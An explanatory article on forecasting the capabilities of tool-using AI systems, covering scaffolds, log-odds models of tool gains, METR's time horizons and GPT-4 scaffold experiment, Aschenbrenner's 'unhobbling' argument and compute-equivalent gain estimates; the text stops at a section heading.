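# Forecasting the capabilities of AI systems that use tools

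## What is being forecast when a model is given tools?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually extend a measured trend. The best-measured trends describe AI models, which are large neural networks that take in text and produce text. People increasingly run these models inside larger systems that let them search the web, run code or hand work to other programs. Such a system can often do things the model cannot do alone, so a forecast for the model does not directly apply to the system. Forecasting the system from the model requires distinguishing which capabilities come from the model and which come from the rest of the system.

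### One task, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks a booking assistant for the cheapest flight from Boston to Denver on Friday. A program assembles a text containing the request, standing instructions and a list of functions the model may call, here a flight search and a booking function. The model receives this text and outputs a structured request to run the search for those cities and that date. The program runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model receives the longer text and outputs a second request, to book the cheapest flight. The program books it, adds the confirmation to the text and calls the model again. This time the model outputs only a message for the traveller, and the loop ends.

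The neural network in this story is the model. The flight search and the booking function are tools. A tool is anything outside the model that the model can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter, an external service or even another model. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the program that assembles the text, runs the tools and decides when to stop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms, though Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the field's vocabulary as blurred. A model together with its scaffold and tools is a tool-equipped system, or agent.

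In Anthropic's flight-booking example, the outcome that counts is whether the airline's database holds a reservation, even if the agent's final message says it has booked the flight. Such a score measures the whole system. The model may pick the right flight and the system may still fail because the search returned stale prices or the scaffold cut the confirmation out of the text.

Scaffolds vary a good deal. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs most of its tests with two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one call to the model gives strategic advice before every action, several parallel calls propose actions, and further calls rate the proposals. The scaffold then executes only the best-rated one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs a simple loop with a better file editor. InfoQ's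 *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that this loop also has to manage how much text the model receives. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold's work into six parts: what the model observes, how the scaffold assembles its context, the control loop, the available actions, stored state, and checks on the result.

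### Two meanings of "base model"

Researchers who ask what tools add to a "base model" may mean either of two things. Developers first train a network to predict text, which produces a pretrained model, and then train it further to follow instructions, to reason at length and, increasingly, to call tools. In writing about training, "base model" generally means the pretrained model, but in writing about agents it often means whatever model the scaffold is built around. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), for instance, splits an agent's capability between "base model" and scaffold. The term "underlying model", meaning the trained model as its developer released it, avoids the confusion.

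The measured gain from tools depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical case, a pretrained model solves 10% of a set of tasks, and the released version solves 30% without tools and 60% with them. The gain is 30 points measured from the released model without tools, but 50 points measured from the pretrained model, which includes the effect of all the training that taught the model to use tools. Guo and colleagues describe a continuing shift of planning, tool use and error recovery from the scaffold into the model's training. As that happens, part of the gain once attributed to the scaffold becomes part of the trend for released models, so a forecaster who adds the old gain to the new trend counts that part twice.

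### What the trends measure

Three measures of progress recur in this field, and they differ in how much of the scaffold they already contain.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It describes only the model. Its drawback is that developers often keep it secret, as *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single score for each model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical method behind the index. It gives a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope particular to the benchmark, and σ is the S-shaped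 logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the paper's units, the leading models gained about 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Many of the benchmark scores come from outside Epoch, and these generally do not use the same scaffold for every model, so the index reflects some progress in scaffolds as well as progress in models.

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Shortly afterwards, a correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each test combines a model with a scaffold that supplies tools, and that staff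 choose a suitable scaffold for each model. The horizon trend therefore already describes systems with tools, so adding a full allowance for tools would be a mistake, though an allowance for better tools than METR's may still be appropriate.

### Offset, slope and a moving target

One equation holds most of the positions that people take on what tools add:

log-odds(score) = a + b·S + g·T + d·S·T

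S is the strength of the underlying model on some scale, and T is 1 if the system has a given set of tools and 0 if it doesn't. The log-odds of a success rate p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The constant a reflects how easy the tasks are, and b reflects how fast scores rise with model strength.

If d is zero, tools add the same amount, g, to every model's log-odds. On a plot of log-odds against strength, the line for systems with tools is then parallel to the line for models without them. If d is positive, the line for systems with tools is steeper, so stronger models gain more from the same tools. If d is negative, the gain shrinks as models improve and becomes a loss if extrapolated far enough, which is a reason not to extrapolate it far. The value of g also depends on where the strength scale has its zero. Since the zero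 of the ECI is arbitrary, it makes sense to measure S relative to a reference model such as GPT-5, so that g is the gain for a model of that strength.

The tools can also improve while the model stays the same, in which case g itself rises over time. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an analysis of the leaderboard for the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, reports three submissions from different dates that paired a scaffold called epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks, a total rise of 0.95 in log-odds. Some of that rise may come from the model, because Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and the model label does not distinguish them. On a chart of scores by date, better tools are hard to distinguish from a positive d because models and tools both improve over time, but running old models with new tools separates the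 two effects.

Ge and colleagues tested whether d is zero on coding tasks. Their model predicts success as σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty), with no term for how well a given model and scaffold suit each other. They compared this plain sum with a version that lets the scaffold's effect vary by model. Both scored 0.939 on a measure of how well predictions rank successes above failures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This slightly favours the simpler formula, but the test hardly distinguishes between very different formulas, since using only the larger of the two abilities, or only the smaller, still scored 0.937. *Coding Agents Have Converged* also fits scores as a sum of scaffold and model effects, which accounts for 98.9% of the variation. However, that fit uses 16 free parameters to cover 10 scaffolds and 7 models with only 20 averaged scores, so it could match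 the scores closely even if the effects did not simply add. Ge and colleagues caution that model and scaffold abilities may stop being independent as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

Even an accurate d would capture only the part of the interaction that varies with model strength. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 does better with Triframe. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a scaffold that puts worked examples in the prompt is joint best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but second worst for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested the same models with different scaffolds on reproducing published research. It concludes that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable", because the scaffold limits which routes to a solution are open and the model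 determines how well the agent follows them.

### Why a constant gain can look like a shrinking one

The equation uses log-odds because percentages compress gains near the top and bottom of the scale. An offset of 1 raises a score of 10% to 23%, 50% to 73%, and 90% to 96%. These are gains of 13, 23 and 6 points, although the tools contribute the same amount in log-odds each time. If a model line's score without tools rose from 50% to 90%, the gain in points from tools would fall by about three quarters, and an observer might conclude that stronger models need tools less.

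The estimates by Ge and colleagues show how far this can mislead. They put the scaffold Simple Codex 1.07 above the scaffold Terminus 2 in log-odds. Applying their formula to a task of average difficulty on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and the much harder GSO, gives these chances of success:

| Benchmark | Model | With Terminus 2 | With Simple Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Kimi K2.5 (weaker) | 69% | 87% |
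| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 (stronger) | 92% | 97% |
| GSO | Kimi K2.5 (weaker) | 15% | 35% |
| GSO | Claude Opus 4.6 (stronger) | 48% | 73% |

On the easier benchmark the stronger model gains 5 points and the weaker one 18. On the harder benchmark the stronger model gains more, 25 points against roughly 20. In all four rows d is zero by construction. (The scaffold values are rough, since 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data.)

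In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to their scaffold, then tested this on GAIA, a set of questions for assistants with tools. The prediction held only on the easiest level, and on a harder level the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds. A positive d could produce that pattern, but so could a constant offset when scores are reported as percentages.

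Ho and colleagues note that faulty questions can keep scores below 100%, and that guessing alone gives about 25% on four-option questions. If the true ceiling is 95%, gains shrink as scores approach it, even on the log-odds scale, unless the analyst first rescales the scores.

### From an offset to months

Forecasters often express the effect of tools as the time model progress alone would take to deliver the same improvement. If d is zero and log-odds rise steadily, this time is g divided by the yearly slope. In the fit by Ge and colleagues, GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an ability of 2.01, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, has an ability of 3.44. The slope is therefore about 2.9 a year, which makes the offset of 1.07 between the two scaffolds equivalent to about four and a half months of progress. This estimate is unreliable because the slope is based on only two models.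 Dividing g by the gain per tenfold increase in training compute, instead of per year, gives the base-10 logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the tools.

An offset g in the log-odds of success can also be expressed as a change in time horizon. METR (2026) models the chance of success as σ(β(log h − log t)), where h is the agent's 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Adding g to the log-odds is therefore equivalent to multiplying h by e^(g/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour imply a β of about 0.6. An offset of 1 then multiplies the horizon by 5.3, which is 2.4 doublings. This corresponds to seven months of progress if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or more than fifteen months if it doubles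 every 196 days.

How steeply success falls with task length matters as much as the doubling time. METR refitted the curve after counting every task under 15 minutes as a success, and got a 50% horizon of 9 hours and an 80% horizon of just over 2 hours. Those values imply a β of about 0.95, which shrinks the same offset to four and a half months at the 89-day doubling time. Stating the value of tools in months therefore requires assumptions about both how fast models are improving and how steeply success falls with task length.

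If d is not zero, the lead in time changes by d/b years every year. If d is a tenth of b, systems with tools would pull another five weeks ahead of bare models each year.

### Three things a forecast can mean

The forecast "the model will score 80% next year" can refer to at least three quantities, even after the forecaster has specified whether the score is the success rate on one attempt or pass@k (the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts).

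A forecast with a fixed scaffold predicts how well next year's model will do in the software that testers use now. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, provides data of this kind because every model is run in the same scaffold, Terminus 2. These scores isolate progress in the model, and the trend in that progress is nearly enough to forecast them. They may be a poor guide to the performance users will get, particularly if the scaffold suits some models better than others.

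Forecasting for the best scaffold available today also requires g and d, and a search over scaffolds for each model. The search introduces bias, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. On SWE-bench, repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model differed by a median of 27 tasks out of 500. METR limits this bias by choosing the scaffold on a small development set and measuring performance on separate tasks.

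The best scaffold at a later date is the hardest of these to forecast, because it also requires a forecast of g. It also requires two dates, one for the model and one for the tools. For a model that is already public, the first date is fixed and only the second varies. Developers face this situation when they evaluate a model's safety before release, because they test it with this year's scaffolds and users may still be running it with next year's.

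## What does the "unhobbling" argument claim, and how has it held up?

The best-known case for expecting large gains from tools is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI*, published in June 2024 as the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his book-length essay on the near future of AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher.) Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses "unhobbling" to mean removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He predicted that by 2027 unhobbling would turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues, able to work alone on a project for weeks.

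### Three sources of progress

Aschenbrenner counts progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better training methods had been saving compute at about the same rate. He calls the combination "effective compute" and estimates that it rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5.

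Unhobbling is his third source. He compares the models of the time to a person who has to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Asking the model to write out its steps, a technique called chain of thought, removes that limit. *Situational Awareness* gives several more cases:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Raters liked a small model trained this way as much as an untreated model more than 100 times its size.
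- Chain of thought was worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on maths and reasoning problems.
- GPT-4 solved about 2% of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench, against 14% to 23% with the scaffold of Devin, an early coding agent.
- Further training after release raised GPT-4 from about 50% to 72% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

The list also includes web browsing, running code and longer context, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once.

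Aschenbrenner says unhobbling is hard to measure on the same scale as compute and efficiency, though he judges its gains to be at least roughly as large. His forecast is therefore five orders of magnitude of effective compute, plus "step-changes" in usefulness that he does not quantify.

He also wrote that models in mid-2024 still had no long-term memory, could not operate a computer as a person does, and knew nothing about the company they were working for. Above all, they could not think for long. He estimated that GPT-4 could coherently use only a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning. He equated that with a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens with months.

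Aschenbrenner estimated the value of extra thinking time using a result from the board game Hex. Jones had found in 2021 that 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. At that rate, 10,000 times more thinking would be worth roughly 1,000 times more training, or very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner claims only that this would follow if language models behaved like Hex programs. The costs also differ, because a developer pays for training once, while users pay for thinking time on every problem.

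The argument rests on four premises:

- Models already have the abilities, and the usual ways of running them keep those abilities out of reach.
- Removing a limit costs little compared with training a larger model.
- Enough limits remain for their removal to matter through 2027.
- The gains come on top of those from compute and efficiency.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

Aschenbrenner cites one experiment that held the pretrained model fixed while improving everything around it. METR ran the experiment in March 2024 to estimate how much more capable a model might become after a safety test if its developer, or someone who had stolen it, worked on it further.

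The test set had 195 tasks in 12 families. Agents had to repair misconfigured servers, build small web services, answer difficult science questions with web access, and make rough numerical estimates without it. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution needed.

METR built four scaffolds that roughly reproduced a year of its own progress. The "basic" scaffold had a short prompt and could run Bash commands and Python code. The "chat" scaffold used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls. "All tools" added file editing, web browsing, vision and aids to structured reasoning. The most elaborate scaffold generated eight possible actions at every step and used a second model, trained by METR on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best.

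METR first ran the basic scaffold with successive versions of GPT-4, then kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffold. The table shows the main steps. The 20% figure comes from *Situational Awareness*, and the log-odds follow from the success rates.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Basic | 5% ± 2 | −2.9 |
| First release, March 2023 | Basic | about 20% | −1.4 |
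| Update, June 2023 | Basic | 30% ± 6 | −0.8 |
| Update, June 2023 | All tools, with rated actions | 38% ± 6 | −0.5 |

OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, which METR found comparable to the effect of replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points. In log-odds, OpenAI's contribution was nearly six times as large as METR's (2.1 versus 0.36). The June update alone added more than all of METR's work.

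The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points. More elaborate scaffolds also don't always help. Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

In this experiment, the developer put most of the gain into the model itself, so anyone who switched to the June version got it without building anything. Much of what Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling is therefore already part of the trend for released models.

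The experiment cannot show how much tools help compared with no tools, because even the weakest agent could run code. Its 8 points are the difference between a minimal set of tools and a better one. This helps explain why the SWE-bench gains look so much larger. Going from 2% to between 14% and 23% is a gain of 2.1 to 2.7 in log-odds, but the baseline there was GPT-4 without an agent scaffold.

METR lists reasons its estimates could be wrong in either direction. It chose tasks that it expected to separate these agents, which probably exaggerates the differences between them. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so its 5% baseline may be too low. In the other direction, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which limited it to training on examples of good answers. Cybersecurity and AI research together also made up only 3% of the weighted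 score, compared with about 61% for question answering and reasoning, and dangerous tasks may have more room for easy gains if OpenAI had trained less for them.

The models' age is another limit. GPT-4 came out in 2023, before developers trained models heavily to act as agents, so results from it alone can't show how much a newer model would gain from a rich set of tools. A newer model might gain more because it knows how to use them, or less because it already plans and checks its work without help.

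### Objections to the argument

Chain of thought is the clearest evidence for latent ability. It changes only the request, so the model must already have been capable of the better answer. Most of Aschenbrenner's other examples are less clear. Training on human feedback changes the model itself, and a search engine supplies facts that the model may never have learned. Calling all of these "unhobbling" makes the evidence for latent ability look broader than it is.

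Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argues that access to tools does not give a model the judgement to use them. The model must still decide which tool to call, when to call it and which results to trust, and he thinks this already requires general intelligence. He sees the same weakness in chain of thought, because the model must pick the right intermediate questions and answer each correctly. He also points out that Aschenbrenner states much of the case for unhobbling in conditionals such as "it could".

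Progress since 2024 has weakened the pessimistic half of this objection. Kannegieter cited the ARC puzzles, on which the best AI system scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this model scored 97.5% on the original version of the test. Agents also choose among tools well enough to finish some tasks that take experts many hours. Because these results came from newly trained models, they show that the missing judgement was attainable but leave open whether GPT-4 already had it.

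Other critics complain that the word makes the theory hard to refute. Aschenbrenner puts GPT-4 at the level of a bright high-school student and attributes most of its failures to hobbling, so when it fails at something any such student can do, the failure need not count against his theory. His more specific claims can be refuted. For example, he wrote that an AI colleague would probably need a somewhat better underlying model than GPT-4, "but possibly not even that much better". METR's best GPT-4 agent failed 62% of a set of moderately easy tasks, which gives that claim little support.

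A third complaint is that Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude refer at different points to compute, efficiency and capability. His defenders reply that arithmetic operations can be counted, that efficiency is the compute saved at equal performance, and that unhobbling can be converted into a compute-equivalent gain. The conversion is legitimate, but it gives a different answer for each test. Human feedback was worth a factor of more than 100 when measured by raters' preferences, and chain of thought a factor of more than 10 when measured on maths, while a survey by Davidson and colleagues put many enhancements between 5 and 30. Multiplying a gain in raters' preferences by a gain in maths gives a number with no clear meaning, which undermines the premise that the gains can simply be multiplied together.

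Critics also see no reason for the gains from unhobbling to continue exponentially. Developers can keep multiplying compute for as long as they can pay for it, but they can teach a model to think before answering only once. Aschenbrenner himself calls unhobblings "likely finite". This objection doesn't undermine his forecast for 2027, which requires only that developers remove the handful of limits he listed and add five orders of magnitude of effective compute. It does apply to forecasts that assume unhobbling will continue at a fixed yearly rate into the 2030s.

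### Comparing the forecast with events

Aschenbrenner's predictions about the limits themselves have held up well. He suggested that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, notice mistakes and use far more thinking time. Three months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model of that kind. Developers have since released agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard, and coding agents now work for hours without supervision.

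An independent audit in mid-2025 found investment, chip production and electricity use close to Aschenbrenner's forecast. Training compute for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models fell a third to a half of an order of magnitude below the projected line, while xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an order of magnitude above it. The auditor estimated that unhobbling added 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.9, and concluded that his pace looked reasonable.

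That last estimate is weak support. Aschenbrenner's chapter gives no yearly rate for unhobbling, so the half order of magnitude that the auditor tested was an interpretation. The estimate also treats ratios of task performance as if they were ratios of compute. A rise in score from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both count as a factor of two, although the first is a gain of 0.7 in log-odds and the second is a gain of 1.8. The auditor described the method as heuristic and left open whether growth in these inputs guarantees growth in capability.

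The premise that removing limits takes little compute has held up less well. Early reasoning models used little reinforcement learning compared with their pretraining, but xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining it. Reasoning models also take more compute to use. In one comparison, a reasoning model's chains of thought were about 30 times longer than those of the model it came from, and the extra length raised the score far more than the training did at a fixed length.

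### Does a large overhang remain?

If models have unused abilities, there is an "overhang" of capability that someone could release without pretraining a better model. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses the term differently, for the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them, and describes it as widening. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, applies the idea to differences between countries. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI cannot see how people use other companies' models, and that its figures do not establish an effect on productivity. Even sound figures would describe the uptake of known features, whereas a capability forecast also has to allow for abilities that nobody has found yet.

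People who believe that models have a large overhang of undiscovered abilities point to GPT-3. When OpenAI released it, nobody knew about most of the abilities people later found in it. Companies now move to the next model before they have explored the current one, so each generation may leave more abilities undiscovered. If so, a safety test could miss abilities that already put a model past a danger threshold.

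Sceptics answer that reinforcement learning now finds much of what a model can do. A developer that trains a model on millions of attempts at coding problems has presumably found most of the coding ability within easy reach. Models may still have untapped ability on messy work that is hard to grade, but their performance on the trained tasks gives a rough ceiling for it. Some sceptics allow that very heavy spending on thinking time might give models capabilities otherwise expected over the next 6 to 12 months, though few would pay that much. Sceptics also ask for a concrete task that current models fail but could do with only a better scaffold. Believers reply that being unable to name the next technique is poor evidence against it, since few people could have named chain of thought before it appeared.

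Reasoning models are the strongest evidence for an overhang. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. With no additional pretraining, its success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% (2.6 in log-odds). Even some sceptics accept this as proof that earlier post-training had left a great deal of capability unused.

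METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. That room existed, but using it took reinforcement learning rather than better scaffolds. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, so more thinking time alone did not help them. Reinforcement learning made longer reasoning useful, but it required full access to the model, which METR did not have.

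The size of the overhang therefore depends on which techniques count as releasing it. Sceptics propose asking whether the best model of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if it used the best available techniques. If only prompts, tools and scaffolds may change, METR's experiment suggests that GPT-4 would have stayed well behind its successors. If further training is allowed, R1-Zero shows that an existing pretrained model can make very large gains, at least in maths. But allowing further training weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, because enough of it can also teach a model to do things it could not do before.

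## How much training compute is a tool worth?

A web browser helps a model answer factual questions and a calculator helps it do sums, so their benefits appear on different tests and in different units. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for comparing such enhancements. Their figures come from GPT-3, PaLM, GPT-3.5 and other models of 2020 to 2023, so they are out of date, but the method is still in use and still has the same problems.

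### Four steps to a ratio

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

The method assumes compute-optimal training, in which the developer divides compute between model size and data for the best performance. It also assumes that the extra compute in the third step goes into general pretraining rather than training on the test's subject.

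The third step is the hard one, because training a series of large models just to find C′ would be very expensive. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and usually searched published results for a small model with the enhancement that outscored a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain, because the larger model would need more compute to catch up.

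Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) that can call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Its developers started from GPT-J, an existing model that had taken about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Teaching it to call the tools took roughly 10¹⁹ more, about 0.1% of the original amount. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. A model without tools would therefore need more compute than GPT-3 to match Toolformer, so C′/C is more than about 20 (3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 1.5 × 10²²).

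That figure holds only for those tests. On question answering, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 7, based on a comparison with a different large model. On translation, they found no significant improvement (a gain of 1), even though Toolformer had a translation tool. GPT-J and GPT-3 also differ in architecture and training data, so some of the apparent gain may not come from tools.

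### Gains and costs in 2023

The paper covers tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and extra training data. These are some of its estimates:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | 1 to over 20, by task | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT (web browser) | about 13 on long factual answers | 0.01% | 1 |
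| Retrieval of similar text | almost none to 43, by dataset | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| LATS (coding agent) | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 |
| Chain of thought | about 9 on several tests | none | 10 |
| Second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200 |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, over 67 on hard maths | 10% | 1 |
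| Training on human instructions and ratings | none on many tests, over 3,900 on following instructions | 0.3% | 1 |

Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, so many people other than the developer could afford it. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested that developers leave a safety buffer for later enhancements. Some techniques needed no training but took a lot of compute to run.

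The WebGPT figure measures the effect of practice with a browser rather than access to one. Every model in the comparison could browse, and giving them eight times as many human demonstrations of browsing helped more than increasing the model from 13 to 175 billion parameters. A comparison with plain GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness gave a gain above 220, but WebGPT also generated several answers and submitted the best one.

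LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is the only agent in the table. It makes a model write several versions of a program, test them, reflect on the failures and continue from the most promising version. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with simple prompting on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, although the true figures for both models are unknown.

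Scores collected by Lifland, Becker and Campos in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* make this estimate look unreliable. GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 86.9% of the problems. Four papers tested plain GPT-4 and reported 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%, so GPT-3.5 with LATS only matches the highest of these scores. LATS also takes more compute to run than Davidson and colleagues estimated. They multiplied eight levels of search by five candidates and two model calls to get 80, but the LATS developers confirmed a figure of about 168.

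### Why the figures cannot be multiplied or extrapolated

The equation for tool gains, log-odds = a + b·S + g·T + d·S·T, shows what the ratio depends on. If S is the base-10 logarithm of training compute relative to a reference model, then

log₁₀(compute-equivalent gain) = (g + d·S)/b

The benefit of extra compute, b, is in the denominator. If d is zero and a tool adds 1 to the log-odds, the tool is worth a factor of 10 when ten times more compute also adds 1, but a factor of 10,000 when ten times more compute adds only 0.25. A very large gain may therefore mean only that more training barely helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to maths scores for PaLM and estimated that training on cleaned data was worth a factor of 1,700. Adding a majority vote over many answers raised the estimate to 1.2 million. They considered some of these estimates implausible.

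For many agent tasks the ratio has no meaning, because a model that can only output text cannot book a flight or run an experiment, however much compute went into training it. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for most agents and suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead.

The term d·S makes the gain depend on the size of the model. Chain of thought helped larger models more in the early experiments, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Davidson and colleagues wrote that they did not know how the gains scale with training compute, and they avoided applying their figures to larger models. If d is not zero, the gain also depends on how it is defined. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* defines it as compute saved at equal performance, so a gain of 2 means reaching the same result with half the compute. Under that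 definition, the denominator becomes b + d. If d is a tenth of b, a gain of 20 by the four-step method becomes a gain of about 15.

Some errors push the estimates up, even though the estimates are called lower bounds. Researchers tend to publish tests on which their technique does well. The larger model in a comparison may also be poorly trained, which makes it too easy to beat. The estimate of about 9 for chain of thought relied on the largest PaLM model, which was trained on too little data for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one and the method gave a meaningless 0.05, although chain of thought had raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

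Multiplying the gains from several tools can overstate their combined effect when the tools overlap. Toolformer, WebGPT and retrieval all let a model look up facts, and a model that already has a good search engine gains less from another source of text. Multiplying their highest figures gives 20 × 13 × 43, or more than 11,000. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains fall well below the product, but they could not check because few studies reported the effects of enhancements both separately and together.

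### An attempt to fit a trend

In March 2024 Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to turn these figures into a yearly rate. They were working on risk assessment for SaferAI and wanted to know how much more capable a model might become after its developer released it or someone stole it.

They first adjusted each gain to an imagined average task. WebGPT's gain on question answering was about 20x, but they counted it as 8x because it helped with only some kinds of task. They then discounted for overlap by raising each later gain to a power below 1. Retrieval counted as 2^0.2 and Toolformer as 7^0.3, so the combined gain from the three tools was 16x, rather than the 112x they would get by multiplying 8, 2 and 7.

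To combine the five categories of enhancement, they sorted the category totals from largest to smallest and computed

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

M is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how well the categories combine. They chose 0.6, partly by intuition, and with that value the fitted total grew by one order of magnitude a year. The table shows how the result changes with M. Its last column applies their formula to their category totals for late 2023, which were 16 for tools, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds, 161 for choosing among answers and 169 for data.

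| M | Fitted growth (orders of magnitude a year) | Total gain, late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1,200 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 5,700 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 46,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 million |

Lifland and colleagues considered all four values of M defensible, but the total for late 2023 varies by a factor of about 2,000 depending on which value is used. Their one useful observation of how enhancements combine came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. LATS alone was worth a factor of about 400 and ReAct alone a factor of about 4. Together they were worth about 1,850, slightly more than the product of the two. This surprised Lifland and colleagues because they had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant. But this result depends on extending a straight line far beyond the two models that define it.

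The central total, a general factor of 46,000, also conflicts with a judgment by Lifland and colleagues. They thought it practically impossible for enhancements to bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming, which would limit GPT-2's gain on that task to a factor of less than 10,000.

They concluded that the data were insufficient and asked readers not to take the slope too seriously. The published results came from different underlying models and rarely tested combinations of enhancements. Newer scaffolds also used more compute, so some of the apparent progress came from the extra compute. They recommended keeping the model fixed, testing many combinations on the same benchmarks, and forecasting the scores directly instead of converting them to compute.

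METR's GPT-4 experiment comes close to that design, and it suggests a slower rate for scaffolds. A year of scaffold work improved performance about a third as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, though the gain was statistically uncertain. If that replacement is worth a tenfold increase in training compute, the scaffold work was worth about a third of an order of magnitude, or roughly a doubling. The experiment left out most of the fine-tuning that the SaferAI trend counts.

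### Measurements since 2023
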